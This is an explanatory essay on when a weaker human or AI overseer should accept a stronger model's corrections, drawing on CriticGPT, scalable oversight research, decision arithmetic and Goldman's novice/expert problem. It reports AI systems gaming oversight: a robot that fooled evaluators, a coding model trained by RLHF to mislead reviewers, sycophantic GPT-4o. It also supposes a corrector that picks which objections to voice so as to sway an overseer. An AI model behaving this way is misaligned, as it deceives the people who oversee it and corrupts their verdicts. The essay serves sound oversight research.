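# When a Weaker Overseer Should Accept a Stronger Model's Corrections

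## What it means for an overseer to be corrected

People check the work of AI systems, and increasingly other AI models do too. The overseer is whoever gives the verdict that counts, such as that a program is correct or an answer is false. The overseer is often less capable than the system under review, and a more capable party, human or AI, may dispute the verdict. That party is the corrector, and its claim that the verdict is wrong is a correction. Many corrections are true, but some are false and convincing, and a weaker overseer has trouble telling them apart.

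A rater is grading programs written by a chatbot. One task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a folder called /safedir. The chatbot's program works out the file's full path and tests whether it starts with "/safedir". The rater tries one file inside the folder and one outside it, gets the right result both times, and marks the program correct. A stronger model then flags the test as insecure, because an attacker could get around it with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location on the disk). The rater is invented, but the task and the objection come from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), which presents them as a sample of the work of CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques. A critique is a written argument that identifies a fault in a piece of work or in a verdict on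 it.

The rater could lower the mark simply because the stronger model objects. That would be deference, which means adopting a verdict because the corrector holds it, without checking it. In this case a check takes half a minute. The path /safedir2/secret.txt also starts with "/safedir", so the rater feeds it to the program, and the program opens the file. The rater now knows, without having to trust anybody, that the mark should change. The point about symbolic links takes more expertise to test, and so does the critique's recommended repair, a Python function called commonpath. That repair is incomplete because it would stop the similarly named folder but not the link, since it too compares only names.

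Few corrections are so easy to test, and developers have to judge many that are not. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had graded "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had identified a problem. The exercise also had no reference answer, the answer that a study treats as true when it scores verdicts, so a lowered rating shows that the critique persuaded the contractor but not that it was right.

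### Why a wrong verdict travels

Many people work as overseers of AI. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs are among those who grade AI answers for such firms. Expertise and time do not make these overseers reliable. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review, but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did.

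An overseer's verdicts affect more than the output being judged, because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version that used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the human evaluators, so training reinforced the behaviour.

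An error of this kind can spread far from where it began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial case. One reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Yet the habit also grew in answers produced without the personality, and again in GPT‑5.5, which never launched with it. The company found many mentions of such creatures in that model's training data. Raters who regularly approve the same kind of insecure program would teach a model a more harmful habit in the same way. An isolated mistake probably has little effect because other ratings outweigh it, but a model can learn a consistent one. This is also a reason to be cautious about correctors. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics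 may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and thousands of raters who consult the same critic can all adopt the same mistake.

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. That may be true of the more elaborate proposals, such as debates between models, but OpenAI already uses plain critique. Its paper *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its rating process, and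 an AI reviewer now checks every code change its engineers propose, commenting on some of them. Some developers also replace the human rater with a model. This saves money, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that machine ratings can be brittle or open to exploitation.

### The four outcomes of a correction

Suppose every verdict is either yes or no. A correction is then right exactly when the original verdict is wrong, and there are four possible outcomes.

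| | Overseer accepts the correction | Overseer refuses the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict was wrong** | The overseer repairs an error | Under-deference: the error stands |
| **Verdict was right** | Over-deference: the overseer drops a right verdict | The right verdict survives |

An overseer over-defers when it gives up a right verdict for a wrong correction, and under-defers when it keeps a wrong verdict despite a right correction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions into the same four cells, which it calls over-reliance, correct AI reliance and two kinds of self-reliance. Other researchers use "over-reliance" more loosely, for any acceptance of incorrect advice, whether or not the person was right beforehand. The damage from under-deference is easier to overlook because nothing visibly changes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024)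 gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death.

The table classifies cases by outcome, regardless of the rater's reasons. A rater who lowers the mark on the file program purely out of deference belongs in the same cell as one who ran the test. So does a rater who accepts a critique naming a bug that doesn't exist, if the program happens to contain a real one.

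A low rate of under-deferring or over-deferring proves little by itself, because an overseer can avoid the first error by accepting every correction and the second by refusing every one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Figures from working systems seldom measure that ability. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of their AI reviewer's comments. The remaining comments presumably include both false alarms that the engineers were right to ignore and real bugs that they wrongly dismissed, and some of the changes may have been needless. To limit false alarms, the team wants the reviewer to raise a finding only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of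 checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. The team still considers over-reliance a serious risk, since programmers may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

When a study has reference answers, it can report how often overseers are right with and without a model's help, but this average can be misleading. Suppose an overseer and a model each judge 100 programs, and the model is right about 80 of them.

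| | Right verdicts on the 80 programs where the model is right | Right verdicts on the 20 programs where the model is wrong | Right verdicts on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer alone** | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| **Overseer who sees the model's view** | 68 (85%) | 4 (20%) | 72 |

The total stays at 72 because the overseer gained eight right verdicts and lost eight others. Reporting only the total would suggest that the help made no difference. The exchange is bad because the gains are on the 80 programs where the model's own verdict was already right and available without an overseer. The losses are on the 20 where the overseer was the only safeguard, and it now catches four of the model's mistakes, down from twelve.

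The percentages in the two middle columns have names. Accuracy where the model is right is the share of the model's right answers on which the overseer also gives the right verdict. Accuracy where the model is wrong is the share of the model's errors on which the overseer still gives the right verdict. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write them as q₁ and q₀. If the model is right on a share p of the items, then

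overall accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀.

The invented numbers are plausible. Shi and colleagues had 416 people judge 3,957 items from tests relevant to AI safety, such as spotting a deceptive model or an unsafe plan, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. In one condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale, in random order. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Because the model was right on 65.3% of the items, the rise added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the fall subtracted about 5.6. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without identifying a causal effect. They also scored the model's errors from its separate, unaided answers, which could differ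 from the ones raters saw. Even so, a 16-point drop that barely shows in the average is reason enough to want any study of corrections to report accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

### What "stronger" can mean

Calling a corrector "stronger" conflates three questions: whether it is more accurate overall, whether it is more accurate on the disputed item, and whether it is trying to inform the overseer or to win the argument.

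A corrector can be clearly better overall and still be worse on a recognisable part of the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checker with web search on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, single human raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of raters on 80.6%. The researchers also ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. They chose the cut-off partly because it gave good results on these same sentences, so these figures may somewhat overstate the human lead. Even so, a rater who knew only the overall figures and always deferred to the AI would have done worse on those 280 sentences than the human majority did. Results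 also vary by subject. In tests by Shi and colleagues, deceptive AI behaviour was a topic on which people were comparatively often right when the model was wrong, while on bias and fairness the model was more often the one that was right. Disputed items are also a selection from all items, which puts an arithmetical limit on what an overseer can infer about them from overall accuracy.

To judge whether an AI corrector is trying to inform or to win, it is better to ask whether its training rewarded being right or being accepted than to ask about its motives. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much acceptance can increase with little gain in correctness. A small coding model was trained to pass two very simple tests per program, which simulated how the study's human evaluators checked code. Student programmers then had ten minutes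 to judge each program and could run it. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than those it wrote before training, though the programs were barely more correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write code that was harder to read, had fewer of the slips that people look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while being partly wrong. The reward did not explicitly call for deception. The model was tiny by present standards and the reward cruder than a commercial developer would use, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the same incentive exists wherever training uses approval as a substitute for truth.

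Critiques face the same problem as those programs if training rewards them for convincing people. CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by paying contractors to plant bugs in programs and describe them, so that they could compare each critique with a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. CriticGPT still reported imaginary problems more often than human reviewers did.

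Rewarding approval can also suppress needed corrections. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names those ratings as a likely contributor, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. A model like this may not object when an overseer is content with a wrong verdict. How much weight a persuasive argument deserves therefore depends on what kind of model produced it.

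Medicine offers useful evidence because hospitals have long asked specialists to re-read other doctors' slides and scans, and surgery or the later course of an illness sometimes shows who was right. But a consultant physician is personally responsible for an opinion and shares most of a colleague's training. An AI corrector, by contrast, can dispute thousands of verdicts a day and make the same mistake in all of them, and it may be persuasive because its training rewarded approval.

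## What accuracy alone says about deferring

An overseer who knows only their own accuracy and the corrector's can tell which of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree on a yes-or-no question. To tell how much more likely, the overseer also has to know how often the two make the same mistake.

### When two verdicts conflict

Let h be the share of all items on which the overseer is right, a the share on which the corrector is right, and b the share on which both are. The corrector alone is then right on a − b of the items, and the overseer alone on h − b. With only two possible answers, two conflicting verdicts cannot both be wrong, so these two groups make up all the disagreements:

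chance that the corrector is right, given a disagreement = (a − b) / (a + h − 2b).

The corrector is right in more disagreements than the overseer if a − b > h − b, or equivalently, if a > h. An overseer who has to treat all disagreements alike should therefore always defer to a more accurate corrector and never to a less accurate one.

Take a corrector who is right 90% of the time and an overseer who is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the items. If they tend to stumble on the same items, b is higher, say 68%. Per 100 items:

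| | Both right | Only corrector right | Only overseer right | Both wrong | Disagreements the corrector wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| **Shared errors** | 68 | 22 | 2 | 8 | 22 of 24 (92%) |

When the overseer and corrector share more errors, they disagree less often, but the corrector is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Each additional shared error removes one item from "only corrector right" and one from "only overseer right". The difference between those columns stays at 20, because it equals a − h, but removing five items from each cuts the overseer's column from 7 to 2 and the corrector's only from 27 to 22. In this example, the corrector is right in at least 75% of disagreements whatever the overlap, and in all of them if the overseer is never right alone.

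Independent opinions are valuable here to someone who can tell which party is right. Someone who always could would score 97 with independent errors and 92 with shared ones, while plain deference scores 90 in both cases. So the more errors the two share, the less an overseer loses by deferring, because the overseer had less to contribute. With shared errors, the eight items that both get wrong are also never discussed, because nobody objects.

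Real margins can be much smaller. In data from Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet model was right and the human panel wrong on 15.5% of the items, and the reverse held on 12.7%. The difference, 2.8 percentage points, is the gap between their overall accuracies. When only one side was right, it was the model about 55% of the time, which is only a weak reason to defer. Errors were also more correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41). If that pattern is general, an AI overseer will receive fewer objections than a human of the same accuracy and will share more of the corrector's errors.

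### Sorting disputes by confidence

No rule that has an overseer defer only when the corrector is more confident is safe in general, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each party attaches a probability to its answer and that these probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. They then consider every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and require only that the rule never do worse than the less accurate party. The only rules that meet this requirement are those that essentially always defer to the same party.

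An invented set of 140 items shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Items | Overseer | Corrector | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **108** | 90% sure | 90% sure of the same answer | Both |
| **12** | 90% sure | 60% sure of the opposite answer | Corrector |
| **12** | 60% sure | 90% sure of the opposite answer | Overseer |
| **8** | 60% sure | 60% sure of the same answer | Neither |

Suppose both parties are perfectly calibrated. Each is 90% sure on 120 items and right on 108 of them, and 60% sure on 20 items and right on 12, so each is right on 120 of the 140, or 86%. A rule that follows whoever is surer gets only 108 right, or 77%, if the surer party is wrong in every dispute. This example is contrived, and the pattern is probably uncommon, but the overseer could not detect it from the two parties' separate records. A party's 90% accuracy is an average over all the cases where it is 90%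 sure, and its accuracy may be quite different in the cases where the other party disagrees.

The theorem has one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is always safe to follow, because it is right whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party normally decide and having the other override only obvious mistakes. The rater who fed /safedir2/secret.txt to the program and watched it open the file was practically certain, and could have kept a verdict of "insecure" against any number of confident objections. Without certainty, the overseer needs either some assurance that the two parties' errors are independent or data on how their verdicts jointly relate to the truth. Nobody can assume that a person's errors and an AI's are independent, and getting the data requires measuring the corrector's record.

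The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and does not obviously extend to more. The rule about a and h does extend, in a weaker form. With more than two answers, both parties can be wrong in different ways, so a more accurate corrector is still right in more disagreements than the overseer but may be wrong in most of them. Suppose that each question has four possible answers, that the corrector is right 40% of the time and the overseer 30%, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. When they disagree, the corrector is right 38% of the time, the overseer 24%, and neither of them 38%. The objection "your answer is wrong" is therefore true in 76% of disagreements, but the corrector's own answer is right in only half as many. An overseer can accept the objection and still refuse the replacement, as the rater should have done when CriticGPT found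 a real hole in the file program but recommended a repair that left part of it open.

### The same corrector, two overseers

The share of a corrector's objections that are right depends as much on whose verdicts it is correcting as on the corrector itself, though people often talk as if that share were fixed at, say, three in four. Suppose a corrector objects to 80% of the wrong verdicts it sees and 10% of the right ones, and it reviews 1,000 verdicts from each of two overseers.

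| | Overseer who errs 30% of the time | Overseer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong verdicts, and how many the corrector flags** | 300, of which 240 | 50, of which 40 |
| **Right verdicts, and how many the corrector flags** | 700, of which 70 | 950, of which 95 |
| **Share of corrections that are right** | 240 of 310 (77%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| **Accuracy before, and after accepting every correction** | 70%, then 87% | 95%, then 89.5% |

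The corrector is equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones in both columns, but the second overseer gives it few errors to fix and many right verdicts to change wrongly. Accepting every correction would cut the first overseer's error rate from 30% to 13% but more than double the second's, from 5% to 10.5%. The break-even point is an error rate of one in nine, or about 11%. These results agree with the earlier rule, because accepting every correction amounts to adopting the corrector's verdicts. The corrector is more accurate than the first overseer on that overseer's items (87% against 70%) but less accurate than the second on theirs (89.5% against 95%).

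An objection is eight times as likely when the verdict is wrong as when it is right (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of an error by eight. The odds go from 3:7 to 24:7 (about 77%) for the first overseer, and from 1:19 to 8:19 (about 30%) for the second. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, which requires that nothing else change. That condition is doubtful here. A very good overseer's few mistakes are probably the hard ones, and a corrector that catches 80% of ordinary slips may catch far fewer of those. In that case, the second overseer's 30% is too high.

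The two columns could also describe one rater who errs on 30% of the long programs and 5% of the short ones. That rater should give the same objection from the same model much more weight on a long program. This uses self-knowledge better than comparing degrees of confidence does, provided that the rater has checked those error rates and that the corrector's 80% and 10% hold for both kinds of program.

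### When one error costs more than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let B be what the overseer gains by accepting a correction that is right, and C what the overseer loses by accepting one that is wrong, each compared with refusing it. If the correction is right with probability p, accepting it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the overseer again sides with whoever is more likely to be right. Otherwise, it can be sensible to act on the less likely answer. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

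Suppose an overseer approves or blocks an AI agent's actions, and letting an unsafe action through does nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If the overseer blocks an action and a stronger model objects that it is safe, B is 1, the false alarm avoided, and C is 9, so the overseer should give way only if the objection is at least 90% likely to be right. If the overseer approves an action and the model objects that it is unsafe, B is 9 and C is 1, so a 10% chance is enough. The overseer may therefore need to accept one kind of objection and reject the other, even if the model is equally accurate on both. For example, the corrections offered to the first overseer in the table are right 77% of the time, so that overseer should accept "this is unsafe" and reject "this is safe".

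The conclusion about the second overseer can reverse when some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 1,000 of its verdicts were approvals, and the 50 wrong ones let unsafe actions through. If each unsafe action approved counts as a loss of 9 and each safe action blocked as a loss of 1, the total loss is 450. Accepting every correction catches 40 of the unsafe actions but blocks 95 safe ones. The loss falls to 185, with 90 from the ten unsafe actions that remain and 95 from the false alarms. The overseer is right to accept the corrections, even though most of them are wrong and its accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5%.

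Medicine has long used the same arithmetic. Under the threshold model, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), so a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving at any probability above 10%. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested this model by giving 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of acute leukaemia with varying benefits and harms. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the model predicts. A version that combines the calculation with anticipated regret matched the answers better than the formula alone, although the cases stated what the formula recommended. The survey was small and used only written cases, but it suggests that professionals can move their threshold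 in the right direction when they are told the stakes.

The overseer can often check a correction before accepting or refusing it. Checking takes effort, which Trębacz and colleagues count against every finding their code reviewer might raise. A check that would settle the matter is worth doing whenever the effort is smaller than the expected loss from accepting or refusing without checking, whichever loss is lower. For the rater with half a minute to spare and a security hole at stake, such a check would nearly always be worth doing.

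### Choosing and averaging

Many judgements are numbers rather than verdicts, such as a score out of ten or a probability that a program is safe. An overseer whose number differs from the model's can keep it, adopt the model's or settle in between. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades by asking people to make an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and then letting them revise their own.

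*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates averaging with the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The participant first guesses 1905, and the adviser guesses 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so both are off by more than 35 years, but the midpoint is off by less than two. Averaging helps when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, because the errors partly cancel. When both fall on the same side, the midpoint is only as far off as the two guesses are on average. In the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, people commonly misjudged the benefit of averaging, though less so when it was made easier to see that the estimates fell on both sides of the truth.

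Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging two estimates with choosing one of them outright. Which is better depends on how far apart the two parties are in accuracy, how likely the person is to recognise the more accurate one, and how much their errors overlap. Averaging was better in most settings, but people preferred to choose, and most participants would have done better if they had always averaged. Choosing is better when the gap in skill is both large and easy to see. A short calculation shows that, for independent estimates that are correct on average, adopting the corrector's number beats averaging only when the corrector's average squared error is less than a third of the overseer's. At exactly a third, the two methods do equally well, and the best policy is to give the corrector 75% of the weight. A much stronger AI model could well meet that condition on some tasks, but the overseer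 would need to know which ones.

Opposing yes-or-no verdicts can't be averaged, so an overseer who must approve or block has to choose one. If both parties state probabilities, the overseer can average them and compare the result with the cost threshold. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, report that the average of several people's probabilities is generally better than the separate estimates. Their theory predicts that averages are most informative when the errors are independent. The average can still be wrong. In the 140 items above, averaging "90% yes" with "40% yes" gives 65% yes, which favors the wrong answer every time.

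In practice people move too little towards an adviser. Yaniv asked 30 students to date fifteen historical events, showed them estimates from other students, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The weight a student gave the adviser could run from 0, which means ignoring the adviser, to 1, which means adopting the adviser's date. The average was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weight was 0.44. Someone who had guessed 1905 for the canal would typically have moved to about 1885. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had earlier reported the same discounting, and also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. *Seeking advice* calls the underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in the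 field.

Underweighting advice did rather little harm in the dating task. Advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small for the study to confirm. Most of the benefit came from giving a second opinion any weight at all. Underweighting can do more harm in yes-or-no verdicts, where an overseer who leans slightly too far towards their own view keeps the whole error.

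Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but cannot see the adviser's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation and a rival one, that people think too highly of themselves, and concluded that neither accounts for the effect well enough. It also found that people who often ignored advice on their own estimates readily averaged the estimates of two strangers. If Yaniv's explanation is even partly right, the results may not carry over to an AI corrector, which can supply as many fluently written reasons as anyone could want. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study saw a model's candidate answers with rationales, and they erred towards the model.

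Discounting advice may also be more reasonable than it looks. A thesis chapter titled *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring habits from a world where trusting too easily can end very badly, and that these habits look like mistakes in the laboratory because the advisers there are honest. One of Yaniv's own experiments supports this a little. A computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each participant's estimate or subtracting it, so half the advice pointed away from the truth. Participants who thought the advice was other people's estimates still gave it a weight of around 0.3, which would be too low for a good adviser but was slightly too high here, and their accuracy barely improved.

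### Correctors that choose when to speak

The arithmetic so far applies to a corrector that judges every item and reports every disagreement, but real correctors are selective. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately built a reviewer that misses some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms, and it comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's coding agent writes by itself. Developers can instruct it to mention only the most critical problems or to share as many findings as possible. The same model's corrections can therefore be nearly always right or frequently wrong depending on the instruction, so a track record measured under one instruction does not transfer to the other.

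The 90% corrector and the 70% overseer, whose errors are independent, disagree on 34 items in 100, and the corrector is right on 27 of them. If it voices only its safest objections, perhaps 20 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, its corrections are right 95% of the time. But its silence is then weaker evidence that the overseer is right. If it voiced every disagreement, only 3 of the 66 verdicts it let pass would be wrong, or about 5%. With only the safest objections voiced, 10 of 79 are wrong, or 13%. Selection can also make the corrections less reliable. If the corrector voices all seven of its wrong objections and just three of the right ones, its corrections are right 30% of the time, though its overall accuracy is still 90%. When the corrector chooses which disagreements to voice, a and h put no limit on how often the corrections that reach the overseer are right.

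An honest corrector has no reason to choose its objections that way, but one whose training rewarded acceptance might drift towards objecting where the overseer gives in easily and keeping quiet where the overseer is stubborn and wrong. Yaniv distinguishes advice, which people seek to improve a decision, from influence, which aims to move the decision in a preferred direction. If the corrector is trying to influence the overseer, the 80% and the 10% are no longer fixed properties the overseer can look up, because they change with what the overseer has shown it will believe. The cost threshold can be exploited in the same way. If an overseer is known to accept "this is unsafe" at a probability of 10%, such a corrector can make it block nine safe actions for every unsafe one without the overseer breaking the rule.

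## When a convincing argument is good evidence

So far the overseer has considered only how often each party is right and ignored the corrector's reasons. Most corrections come with reasons, and an overseer who can't check them will still find some convincing and others not. That reaction is evidence of whether the correction is right, though like a medical test, it can be informative or nearly useless.

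### What being convinced is worth

When a critique convinces the overseer, the overseer should multiply its prior odds that the critique is right by the strength of this evidence. That strength is the chance that the overseer would be convinced if the critique were right, divided by the chance that it would be convinced if the critique were wrong.

| | Plain corrector | Persuasive corrector |
|---|---|---|
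| **Chance of convincing the overseer when right** | 70% | 95% |
| **Chance of convincing the overseer when wrong** | 20% | 90% |
| **Chance that a convincing critique is right** | 78% | 51% |
| **Chance that an unconvincing critique is right** | 27% | 33% |
| **Right decisions by an overseer who accepts whatever convinces** | 75% | 52.5% |

For the plain corrector the ratio is 70/20, or 3.5, so even odds become 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. For the persuasive corrector it is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the odds barely change. The persuasive corrector repairs more wrong verdicts (95% against 70%), so it would score higher in a study that counted only repairs. But it also persuades the overseer to abandon 90% of the right verdicts it disputes, so an overseer who accepts its corrections is right only slightly more than half the time.

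Persuasiveness does no harm if it comes from making true points clearer. If a corrector convinced the overseer 95% of the time when right and still only 20% when wrong, a convincing argument would raise the overseer's belief that the correction was right to 83%. Persuasiveness is harmful when it works equally well for true and false claims. Training that rewards acceptance can reinforce either kind of persuasiveness, and in Wen and colleagues' study, the small coding model gained approval with hardly any gain in correctness.

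The starting odds still matter. A convincing critique from the plain corrector would raise the probability that a correction is right from 77% to 92% for one overseer and from 30% to 60% for the other. A convincing critique from the persuasive corrector would barely raise it, to 78% and 31%.

An overseer may feel equally convinced by both correctors, so they can't use that feeling to tell them apart. Something outside the argument has to make false critiques less likely to succeed or to appear.

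A convincing argument can be good evidence when the overseer can check its claim. Suppose a critique must name an input on which the program fails, and the overseer runs that input. The critic can supply a failing input for 80% of real faults, and the overseer is fooled by only 5% of imaginary ones. If real and imaginary faults are equally likely beforehand, a critique that passes is 94% likely to be right, regardless of how well the critic writes.

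An opponent who argues against the corrector can also help, but only if it is easier to expose a false correction than to discredit a true one. Suppose the opponent cuts the corrector's success rate from 90% to 40% when the corrector is wrong, and from 95% to 80% when it is right. The ratio of the success rate when right to the success rate when wrong rises to 2, and the overseer's belief rises to 67%. An opponent who halves both rates leaves the ratio unchanged, so the overseer's belief doesn't improve. Debate experiments with weaker judges test which of these happens.

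A penalty for falsehood instead changes which critiques the corrector makes. If it deters three in four of the persuasive corrector's false critiques and none of its true ones, the share of its critiques that are right rises from 50% to 80% before the overseer reads anything. This can protect an overseer who understands none of the arguments, as long as someone finds out often enough which critiques were false.

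### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably believe one of two experts who contradict each other. A rater with no security training is in this position when a chatbot presents its program as safe and a critic calls it insecure. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have their own reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of the experts (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

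An argument can justify a novice's belief directly or indirectly. The justification is direct if the novice can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, as the rater could after watching the program open /safedir2/secret.txt. It is indirect if the novice can't see this but infers from how one side argues that it knows more. For example, one expert may rebut every point their opponent makes and get no answer to their own. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

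Fluency was always weak evidence that an argument is correct, and it is no evidence when the argument comes from a language model, which can answer any objection fluently within seconds. The lack of a rebuttal is still some evidence if the other side is about as capable. It is much weaker evidence when a weak overseer argues with a strong model without help, because the overseer would probably lose whichever of them was right.

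When one expert has already endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman derives this condition from probability theory. A guru's slavish follower adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is, because the follower would have agreed either way. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong.

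A second model's confirmation of a correction therefore tends to be weaker evidence than it seems. If the second model backs 90% of the first one's right objections and 90% of its wrong ones, its support doesn't change the odds that an objection is right. If it backs only 45% of the wrong ones, its support doubles those odds. Shared training data and methods make the first case more likely, and Shi and colleagues found that the errors of the two models they compared were more correlated than those of people and a model. Asking the same model again can help a little. Jain and colleagues used agreement among 50 runs to find the sentences on which their fact-checker was least reliable, but repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

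Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider basic. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are evaluations by its developer or an outside tester, which inform an overseer only to the extent that the evaluator could tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that grades another model's critiques may share its blind spots.

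A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who understood none of the pharmacology could use that difference. For an AI corrector, the corresponding fact is what its training rewarded. An overseer employed by the developer may be able to look that up, while an outside user usually has to rely on what the developer publishes. Goldman warns that a bias shared across a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, and similar training could give rival models such a bias.

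Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence about whom to trust. A novice can often judge that record without being an expert, because many claims that only an expert can assess today become easy to verify later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the mechanic's repair. Goldman concedes that a juror has no way to look up the witnesses' records. An overseer of AI is better off, because it can test a corrector on thousands of questions with known answers before relying on it. But a corrector that does well on those questions may still do badly on the ones nobody can check, where the overseer most needs help.

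Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that assessing the experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. That may well be true for a juror who has one afternoon to choose between two polished witnesses. The argument is less persuasive when someone can test the expert in advance.

### Refusing to be argued with

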